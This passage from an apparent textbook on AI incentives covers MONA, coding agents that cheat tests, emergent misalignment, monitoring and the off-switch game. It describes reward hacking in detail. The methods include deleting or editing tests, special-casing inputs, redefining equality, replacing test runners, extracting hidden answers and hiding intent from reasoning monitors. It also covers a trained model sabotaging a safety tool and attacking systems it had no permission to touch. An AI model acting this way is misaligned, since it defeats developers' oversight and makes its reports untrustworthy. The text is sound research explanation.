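The theorem explains why a MONA agent gains nothing from making its tests easy to pass, but not why the agent wrote thorough tests when the rater's instructions asked only about validity and correctness. Filan (2025) raised this with David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, in an interview for the podcast AXRP, pointing out that trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write.

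Lindner thought the rater probably had some preference for fuller tests, even though nobody had told it to prefer them. He considered this realistic, since a human judge would also find ten identical tests odd. But the team never ran the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. He expected a MONA agent would not learn to write trivial tests even then, because it would not start out writing them and nothing would push it towards them.

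That may be too optimistic, because trivial tests are also easier to get right. In the problem about capital letters, the MONA agent's more varied tests contained mistakes. A strict rater would give full marks to ten copies of one correct test and a lower score to a thorough set containing an error. In the invented example, if the trivial tests got 1.0 and the thorough ones 0.9, MONA would favour the trivial tests. This would be a single-step hack, which MONA does not address.

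### A gridworld with a camera

To study longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used a gridworld based on a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole on a four-by-four board. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. Episodes last at most 50 steps. If the agent blocks the camera's view with one box, it can get both boxes into the hole.

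For example, the intended behaviour would earn 0.94 points if it took 6 steps, and the hack would earn 1.80 points if it took 20. The approval measured how well a policy that always stops after one box would do from the position the agent had reached. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval because it does not help a policy that puts only one box in the hole.

Farquhar and colleagues computed the best behaviour for agents that optimised over different numbers of steps. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one box. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where the hack brought reward quickly. With a long enough horizon, it always blocked the camera. Longer horizons were safe when blocking the camera took more boxes, but a designer would not usually know how many steps an undiscovered hack requires.

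They then added random noise to the approval. With very noisy approval, an agent with a short horizon often failed to push in any box and needed a longer horizon to do the task well. This narrowed the range of horizons long enough for the task but too short for the hack. It did not eliminate that range, which Lindner put at roughly 5 to 15 steps. With no approval at all, agents also needed a longer horizon, but they hacked less than with very noisy approval.

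Lindner acknowledged that random noise is a mild test. It is unlikely to favour every step of a particular hack, whereas a human overseer may make the same mistake every time. In the interview, he called it an open question whether such mistakes would sometimes reward an agent for preparing a hack.

MONA could also undo a hack that an agent had already learned. Farquhar and colleagues started with a neural network that always blocked the camera, and after they trained it with MONA, it pushed in only one box. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

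A longer horizon usually increases the total reward, but not always. Suppose an upper route pays 1, −10 and 100 over three steps, and a lower route pays −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper route and earns 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the lower route and earns −91. A short-sighted agent could similarly carry out a multi-step hack by luck, if preparing for it happened to score well for another reason. Farquhar and colleagues therefore could not prove that a short horizon rules out every such hack.

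### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues found a similar contrast in a loan experiment. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to hide applicants' nationality in its summaries of their applications and then use it to decide on the loans, but MONA did not. The hack came back when they changed the source of the approval, so that a frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The agent learned to write more favourable summaries for one nationality than for the other, and the frozen model's decisions favoured the same nationality.

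This restored the path

summary → frozen model's decision → approval.

The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later behaviour, but it could coordinate with the frozen model. The same would probably happen in the coding task if approval depended on how many of the tests a frozen coder could pass, because trivial tests would again get more approval.

Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six options, roughly from safest to least safe:

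| Basis of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task personally | Rejects useful actions that the overseer could not follow up |
| The overseer judges the action's value if the agent continues | Rewards only what the overseer can see is useful |
| A prediction market or research team judges the action | May foresee a high reward without noticing how the agent would get it |
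| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Has nearly the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| The overseer uses the real outcome | Is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

In the coding experiment, the overseer judged the value of the tests without seeing the code.

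Better prediction is therefore not always safer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds a policy that maximises the reward as written if approval equals the expected future reward under such a policy. In the camera gridworld, approval that accurately predicted the measured reward would favour blocking the camera.

Filan also concluded that the danger comes from an overseer who foresees that an action will lead to a high reward but misses the bad way the agent would get it. An overseer who does not foresee the reward has no reason to approve the action, and one who sees both the reward and the method will object. His example was an AI that sets up a company that looks certain to make a profit but will do so dishonestly. Lindner agreed that this could happen, especially with prediction markets, but thought such overseers would be uncommon.

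*RLHS* (2025) takes the opposite view of foresight, arguing that an AI's output can influence what evaluators predict and so open a path to reward hacking. It proposes showing evaluators simulated consequences before they give feedback. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this addresses sycophancy, a single-step hack, but invites multi-step hacks like the one in the loan experiment. Both concerns are reasonable, because the methods act on different paths. Simulated hindsight weakens the path through the evaluator's mistaken expectations, while MONA removes the one through later outcomes.

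### The costs and limits of MONA

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, agents sometimes wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this. Under the theorem, the agent also still has an incentive to control its approval, for example by making a bad action look promising.

The method depends on steps that are small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do serious damage. Lindner suggested using the largest step that meets these conditions, because larger steps give the agent more room to find good strategies. For a very capable agent, any step small enough to be safe might be too small to be useful.

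MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled experts at the time, and they recognised it as brilliant only later. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that this was the best example, because Lee and the commentators immediately took the move seriously. He thought some new opening moves found by Go programs would be harder to approve, since their value becomes clear only about ten moves later.

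An overseer can still approve ideas they would not have had. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reflects how well some expert would do after each action, MONA does at least as well as that expert on the measured reward. Lindner said he often recognises good research proposals that he could not have written, and he was optimistic that MONA could produce an agent better than its overseers. Filan suggested testing this by training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur.

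An agent may also have goals that did not come from its reward, and could pursue a long plan even if its training never encouraged one. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it would probably reduce performance. They intended it for more capable systems, whose hacks people might be unable to detect.

### Criticism and a partial replication

Readers of the blog post asked whether an agent trained with MONA would learn actions that impress its judges but achieve nothing, and whether it would be simpler to let the overseer choose the actions. The researchers replied that the trained agent did better on the true goal than the model it started from. This answer is weak for the coding task, as they partly acknowledged, because they had told the agent to be a bad programmer but gave the rater no such instruction.

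Another reader wanted tests on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack. The researchers agreed. They had tried more realistic tasks but could not get multi-step reinforcement learning to work well with the language models of the time. They also tried an auction game, expecting ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two agents to collude. The agents experimented with collusion but went back to competing, just as they did under MONA, so the game could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

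Heath (2026) revisited the camera gridworld in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the data released with the original study, ordinary reinforcement learning hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. MONA hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm what the original data contain but do not come from a full new training run.

Heath also replaced the perfect approval with learned approval from two simple classifiers, which predicted whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to a hack. The best of these agents never hacked, but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and mostly with a single random seed. An agent that can barely push a box is unlikely to block a camera, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval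 is safe.

### Giving the tests to a different model

Developers can also avoid the conflict of interest by having one model write the tests and another write the code. *Code-A1* (2026) reports that a single model that sees its own code while writing tests falls into "self-collusion" and produces trivial tests for easy rewards. Its remedy is to train two models with opposing objectives, rewarding the test writer for valid tests that expose faults in the other model's code. The test writer's decision still affects its reward through how easy the tests are to pass, but easy tests now lower the reward. The resulting coding models did better on standard benchmarks than those trained on tests written by people.

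The model that writes the tests does not have to be the coder's opponent. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote tests for training a separate 14-billion-parameter coder. The coder improved about as much as it did with correct, ready-made tests. Because the coder does not write the tests, it cannot make them easier, but it can still exploit anything they don't check.

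## Coding agents that cheat a fixed test

A coding agent receives a description of the work and a set of automated tests, usually written by somebody else, and it scores well if its program passes them. Developers use these scores to train agents and to compare finished ones. The agent can't choose easy tests, but it may be able to pass the ones it is given without writing a program that works.

### Three paths to a pass

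The designer's utility, G, is how well the software does what the description asks, including in situations that no test covers. The agent's utility is the test result. In the causal influence diagram, the square is the set of changes the agent makes to the files it can reach. Three paths lead from there to the diamond:

- changes → working program → test result
- changes → right answers on the tested inputs only → test result
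- changes → test files, or the software that runs them → test result

The designer intends only the first path. If the agent can read the tests, the diagram also has an information link from the tests to the agent's decision. The second path depends on this link, because the agent must know the tested inputs before it can single them out.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists types of cheating that fit these paths. *Visible-test overfitting* is code that recognises a sample input or file name and returns the expected output. *Test-oracle tampering* changes the tests or their expected outputs, and *evaluation-harness tampering* changes the environment in which they run. The list also includes an agent that searched for an outside solution using the exact wording of the benchmark's task. A company that only wants the software might not object to a copied solution, since it may work well,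 but a researcher would learn very little from it about what the agent can do.

Cheating of this kind is a cobra effect. The overlooked variable, Y, is the state of the test files and everything around them. A programmer who writes tests to find her own mistakes has no reason to falsify them, so Y stays constant and a pass is good evidence that the code works. An agent that gains from the pass itself has a reason to change Y. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose AI assistant ran into failing tests and "just casually deleted my test file". It also cites a June 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways on research engineering tasks. One model misled the scoring software by altering the function that measures time.

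### Tests that reject working programs

Tests can also fail a program that does everything the description asks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers long used to compare coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

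That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, which are more likely to be faulty. If the reviewers were right, though, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, are flawed. OpenAI also had some incentive to find fault with tests its own model had failed.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many programs that worked. Other tests checked for behaviour that the problem description didn't mention. In OpenAI's example, from the Python mathematics library SymPy, the original programmers had fixed three separate faults in one function. The tests covered all three, but the description given to the model mentioned only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

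A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another popular benchmark, are broken.

These errors make cheating more attractive. If the tests reject every correct program, the intended path earns nothing, and an agent can pass only by guessing what the tests check for, remembering the published answer or taking one of the unintended paths. A benchmark with many such tasks partly ranks agents by how willing they are to do these things. Training on such tasks would reinforce this behaviour.

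### Measuring cheating with impossible tasks

It is usually hard to tell from a passing result whether an agent cheated, so Zhong and colleagues made tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They took problems from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming puzzles, and had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways. A *one-off* change replaces a single expected answer with a wrong one. A *conflicting* change keeps the right answer and adds a second test with a different answer for the same input, so that f(2), for example, must equal both 4 and 5.

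Zhong and colleagues told the agents to follow the description where it disagreed with the tests, and not to modify the tests. Any pass therefore means the agent broke its instructions, so the *cheating rate* is the pass rate. They kept only the SWE-bench tasks that neither the original solution nor an empty one could pass, which left 349 in each version. Each LiveCodeBench version had 103 tasks.

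OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, o3 cheated 49% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 about 50%. More capable models generally cheated more, although two newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Models also cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated program before it can find a shortcut.

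The models differed more in how they cheated than in how often. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which accounted for more than 79% of their cheating. GPT-5 and o3 also used three methods that leave the test files alone:

- recognising the test and returning the answer it expects
- counting how often a function has run, so that it can give different answers to the same question
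- redefining what "equal" means, so that a comparison always succeeds.

These rates show what agents do when honest work cannot succeed, which audits like OpenAI's suggest is fairly common. We cannot infer from them how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier.

### Longer tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking on larger projects, with 30 tasks that range from a small program for reading data files to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that check each feature separately. Held-out tests checked the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. The measure of reward hacking is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out ones.

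On SpecBench, every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap remained, and it was larger for smaller models. This need not contradict Zhong and colleagues' finding that more capable models cheat more, because an agent also has a gap if it builds each feature honestly but fails to make them work together. A smaller model may therefore have a larger gap because it makes more mistakes, even if it cheats less. Whether the cause is cheating or mistakes, the visible tests lead the designer to overestimate how well the software works.

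*SWE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on software projects that take many hours. In an audit of 20 tasks, 15 had at least one run that attempted an exploit, but no exploit earned any reward. Some attempts took more than 30 or 40 steps, but they used only 5% to 45% as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as honest runs on the same task. An agent under pressure to save time or computing power would therefore have a reason to try cheating first, even if it usually failed.

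### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating also distorts measurements by outside evaluators. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR uses the tasks a model passes as a proxy for what the model can do.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses strategies that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

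The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon would be shorter than the length of these tasks in the first case, equal to it in the second and longer in the third.

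Each rule depends on an assumption that is hard to defend. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats cheating as proof of ability. Excluding the attempts assumes that the model cheated on a typical sample of tasks, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

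METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR also warns that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

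### When cheating in training spreads

So far the harm has been software that doesn't work and scores that mean little. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether a model that learns to cheat on code also behaves worse in other ways. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat.

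It also learned things nobody had trained it to do. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for their own safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave much more widely.

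Three changes reduced the spread:

- **Preventing the cheating.** A model that never learned to cheat had nothing to generalise from.
- **Safety training on varied tasks.** Ordinary training on human feedback was only a partial repair. The model behaved well in conversation and still misbehaved when it was programming.
- **Permission to cheat.** An *inoculation prompt* tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still cheated, but it misbehaved far less elsewhere. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating had the opposite effect.

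The usual explanation for the last result is that a model that cheats against instructions also learns to be the kind of model that breaks rules. If the model has permission to cheat, cheating is compatible with good behaviour. Anthropic says it already uses inoculation prompts when training Claude, in case some cheating goes unnoticed.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, adapted from ImpossibleBench, and hinted at ways to cheat. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. They then scored worse on tests of misconduct, such as framing a colleague or using blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed. With an inoculation prompt, their scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat.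 Training in a version of the environment with the loopholes closed also reduced misalignment.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission to reward hack before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model ended up more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, with runs scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A developer who only asked the model for its opinions would have expected the documents to work, because its answers about reward hacking were favourable even under hostile questioning.

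Other attempts to reproduce the spread have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained several open models, which reliably learned to cheat but became misaligned only in some runs. Misalignment was highest on average when the prompt asked the model to cheat, the reverse of Anthropic's finding. They say that the low rates of misalignment and wide margins of error make this result hard to interpret.

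Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of coding environments without telling them that any loopholes existed. Both learned to cheat and also cheated on some new tasks, but their scores on six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study stayed near zero. (Kimi sometimes failed one of these tests, but it had also done so before training.) Both models did become broadly misaligned when they learned from written examples of bad behaviour, so they were not immune to misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that training on the coding environments taught the models a set of tricks rather than a new character. They also suggest that earlier studies may have primed their models by describing reward hacking to them in advance.

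Anthropic researchers then tried a larger experiment. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model attacked systems that it had no permission to touch, which the version from before this training never did. But it seemed well behaved wherever there was no obvious grader, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Cheating learned in training can therefore lead to serious misconduct in other scored tasks. The evidence that it corrupts a model's behaviour more generally is less consistent, and seems to depend on the model and on how it learned to cheat. (Whether such a model wants reward for its own sake is a further question.)

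### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key.

In the diagram, the scorer's workings have value of information for an agent whose utility is the score. The agent therefore has an incentive to learn them, even if it has no grudge against the company that holds the information and no interest in the company. It would be hard to remove this incentive by protecting only the answers, since the agent could still gain by learning what the scorer looks for.

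Qi and colleagues' model behaved somewhat differently in a simulation of the incident, where it tried to get the answer key and also tried to take over the grader. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents. Their experiment shows that this training can produce similar behaviour but does not establish how OpenAI's agents came to behave as they did.

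Evidence about motives also relies partly on models' written reasoning, which can be incomplete. Wang and colleagues describe research in which reasoning models often used hints without mentioning them.

### What each repair leaves open

Developers can try to remove an unintended path, or they can leave it in place and try to make the agent avoid it.

| Repair | Change to the diagram | What the agent can still do |
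|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Removes the information link from the tests | Look for ways to uncover them |
| Protect the test files | Removes the arrow to those files | Recognise test inputs, or alter the software that runs the tests |
| Give clearer instructions | None | Ignore the instructions |
| Let the agent report a faulty task | Adds another way to finish | Report a task that is merely hard |
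| Penalise detected cheating | Adds a path through the monitor to the reward | Cheat in ways the monitor misses |

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Hiding also makes overly narrow tests a bigger problem, because an honest agent can't find out which details they check. A capable agent may also uncover tests that its evaluators meant to hide, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

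Read-only tests restored honest performance while blocking the simplest form of cheating. They helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited test files, and much less with models that had other ways to cheat. Yudelson and Ivanov found a similar problem when they built an environment with many tests that agents could not overwrite or special-case. They expected cheating there to require real thought, but GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that launched the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

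**Clearer instructions** can greatly reduce cheating by a model that is already trained. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but only 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. With the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. A strict prompt helped less on the longer SWE-bench tasks, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

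Instructions have much less effect during training, because the reward still favours cheating regardless of the prompt. When Yudelson and Ivanov added a severe warning halfway through training, the models cheated less for a while and then went back to cheating as before. In Anthropic's study, warnings of this kind also made the wider misbehaviour worse. A developer might therefore want a permissive prompt during training, to limit what the model learns from cheating, and a strict one for the finished agent, to prevent cheating.

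**An option to report a faulty task** lowered cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a fairly small drop in honest performance. It reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. These models had nothing to gain from a false report. If developers rewarded reports in training, an agent might learn to give up on difficult tasks, so developers would need a way to check that a reported task was faulty.

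Penalties for cheating depend on how much of it a monitor catches. Zhong and colleagues had other language models monitor the agents by reading their transcripts. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, depending on the monitor. In one case they missed, Claude Opus 4.1 justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would continue to work.

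Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and detected cheating costs a penalty P. If undetected cheating always passes and the monitor catches a fraction q of it, cheating earns on average

(1 − q) − qP.

An agent that passes honestly 30% of the time earns an average of 0.3 from honest work. If a monitor catches half of all cheating, any penalty above 0.4 makes honesty the better choice. On an impossible task, where honest work earns nothing, the penalty has to exceed 1. But if the agent learns to hide its cheating so well that the monitor catches only a tenth of it, the penalty has to exceed 6 even on the ordinary task. A penalty that large would also severely punish an honest agent whenever the monitor wrongly flagged it.

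The penalty gives the agent a reason to learn concealment, because the new path from its decision runs through what the monitor can see. Wang and colleagues report that this has happened. In a study by Baker and colleagues, a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught more cheating than one that saw only its actions. But when the researchers used the first monitor in training, models learned to leave their intentions out of their reasoning and kept cheating.

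This is why METR commended OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning. METR found the model's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

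## An agent that is unsure what its designer wants

A coding agent cheats because its utility is the test result rather than working software. The repairs described so far keep a measurable stand-in as the agent's utility and try to stop the agent from exploiting it. A more radical proposal is to make the designer's utility, G, the agent's objective. Since nobody can write G down, the agent starts out unsure what G is and learns about it from what people do. The agent then has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, because both help it serve G.

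### A game in which only one player knows the goal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that the person acts efficiently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using this method to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that adopted the reward function of someone who wants coffee would want coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches teaches it poorly, because the robot never learns where the spare coffee is.

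Their alternative, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), also known as an *assistance game*, is a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the human.

In the causal influence diagram, the human's action and the robot's action are squares. Both have arrows to the shared utility, as does θ. Information links run from θ to the human's action and from the human's action to the robot's. If we treat the human's policy as fixed, the robot is like a tutor whose utility depends on the district's hidden wishes. The robot can gain by learning θ, but not by changing it.

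Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human also gains by teaching the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, then the robot makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to every value from 0 to 1.

- If the human acts as if alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers only that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8.
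- If she makes one of each, she gets 1.00. A robot that takes this as a sign that she values both about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

She gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2, but only if the robot understands that she is teaching.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot can remain unsure what a perfectly rational person wants even when it watches them, if that person acts as if alone. Suppose tea and coffee are equally likely goals. Someone who wants coffee has one best first move, filling the kettle. Someone who wants tea has two equally good first moves, filling the kettle or fetching the teapot, and chooses each half the time. After seeing the person fill the kettle, the robot should put the probability of coffee at 1 / (1 + ½), or two thirds.

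### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who has already written a reward function can still use this idea. In *inverse reward design*, the agent treats the written reward as a clue to the true one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers tend to choose proxies that work well in the environments they have in mind:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ e^(β × average true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in training).

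A higher β means a more skilful designer. The agent uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward given the proxy.

The paper's example is a robot that crosses a board to reach a target. The designer tests it on grass and dirt but forgets about lava. Rewards that differ only in the value they assign to lava all produce the same behaviour in training, so the written reward contains no information about that value, and the robot's beliefs about it do not change.

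Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the robot assigns equal probability to a lava square being worth −10, 0 or +10. The safe route takes 7 steps, so it is worth −7. The short route takes 3 steps and crosses one lava square, so it is worth −13, −3 or +7. These average −3, so a robot that maximises the average will cross the lava. Uncertainty alone therefore does not make the robot careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst reward function in a sample from its beliefs. It then compares −13 with −7 and takes the safe route.

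In their simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no category for lava and saw each square only as 50 raw measurements. It also resisted a form of reward hacking in which lava looked like the target to one of two sensors, because it headed for a square on which both sensors agreed. All methods did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

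The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar square that held a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. They do not expect the method to work well unless the robot's initial beliefs include something close to the true reward. Their model assumes designers make random errors, and they had not yet tested it with human designers.

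### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure of its objective may also benefit from letting a person switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which it is.

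| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a faultless human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human to decide, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain is the value of the information the robot gets from the human's decision.

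Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting earns

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Waiting is worth more than 2 only if the error rate e is below 0.4, so above that rate the robot stops deferring and acts on its own. If the human presses the switch with probability one half, at random, waiting is worth only 1.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, the robot defers only when the human's error rate e is less than 1 − p. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good will ignore any human who errs more than 5% of the time. Sometimes it should, as when a self-driving car ignores the toddler it is taking to preschool, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. But a robot that is confident and mistaken will ignore people for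 the same reason.

People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the human allow an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a higher β means a less reliable human. This is the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models, with shutdown as the other option. If β is 10, the human errs 27% of the time when the stakes are 10, so the robot waits. When the stakes are 1, the human errs 48% of the time, and the robot acts without asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

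Designers could make a robot more deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but it would then sometimes wait when acting would be better. Suppose the robot should be 95% sure and the human errs 30% of the time. Acting has an expected value of 9 and waiting 6.5, so a robot designed to be only 60% sure will wait and lose 2.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

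Their model also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot could learn about the goal another way, it might disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

### An agent that wants better feedback

Over a longer task, an agent can influence the feedback it learns from. An agent that uses current-reward-function optimisation scores plans by the reward function it has now, and may resist correction or not seek it. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider two designs that learn from the user instead.

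In *direct learning*, the agent's utility depends on the intended reward parameters, θ*, which it never sees. The user's feedback tells it about them but does not determine the reward. The only path by which feedback can affect the agent's utility is

feedback → agent's later actions → state of the world → reward.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative about θ*. They assume that the feedback affects nothing except the agent's actions and contains no information about how the world works. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as it can, then collects diamonds. If it knows that another source of feedback is unreliable, it ignores that source.

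A *counterfactual reward function* is the one the agent would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent predicts this function and tries to maximise it. In the gridworld, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would have told it to value diamonds, so it collects diamonds. The agent gains nothing by changing its actual reward function, except perhaps information about the counterfactual one.

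It is usually good for an agent to want better information, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. In the off-switch example, cutting the human's error rate from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the value of waiting from 3 to 5, so the agent would give up as much as 2 in value to get a more careful answer. It could get one by explaining its plan more clearly or by refusing to let the user leave. The agent will not detain the user if its beliefs about θ* give enough weight to the user's freedom, but if they give it no weight, the agent will count no loss from doing so.

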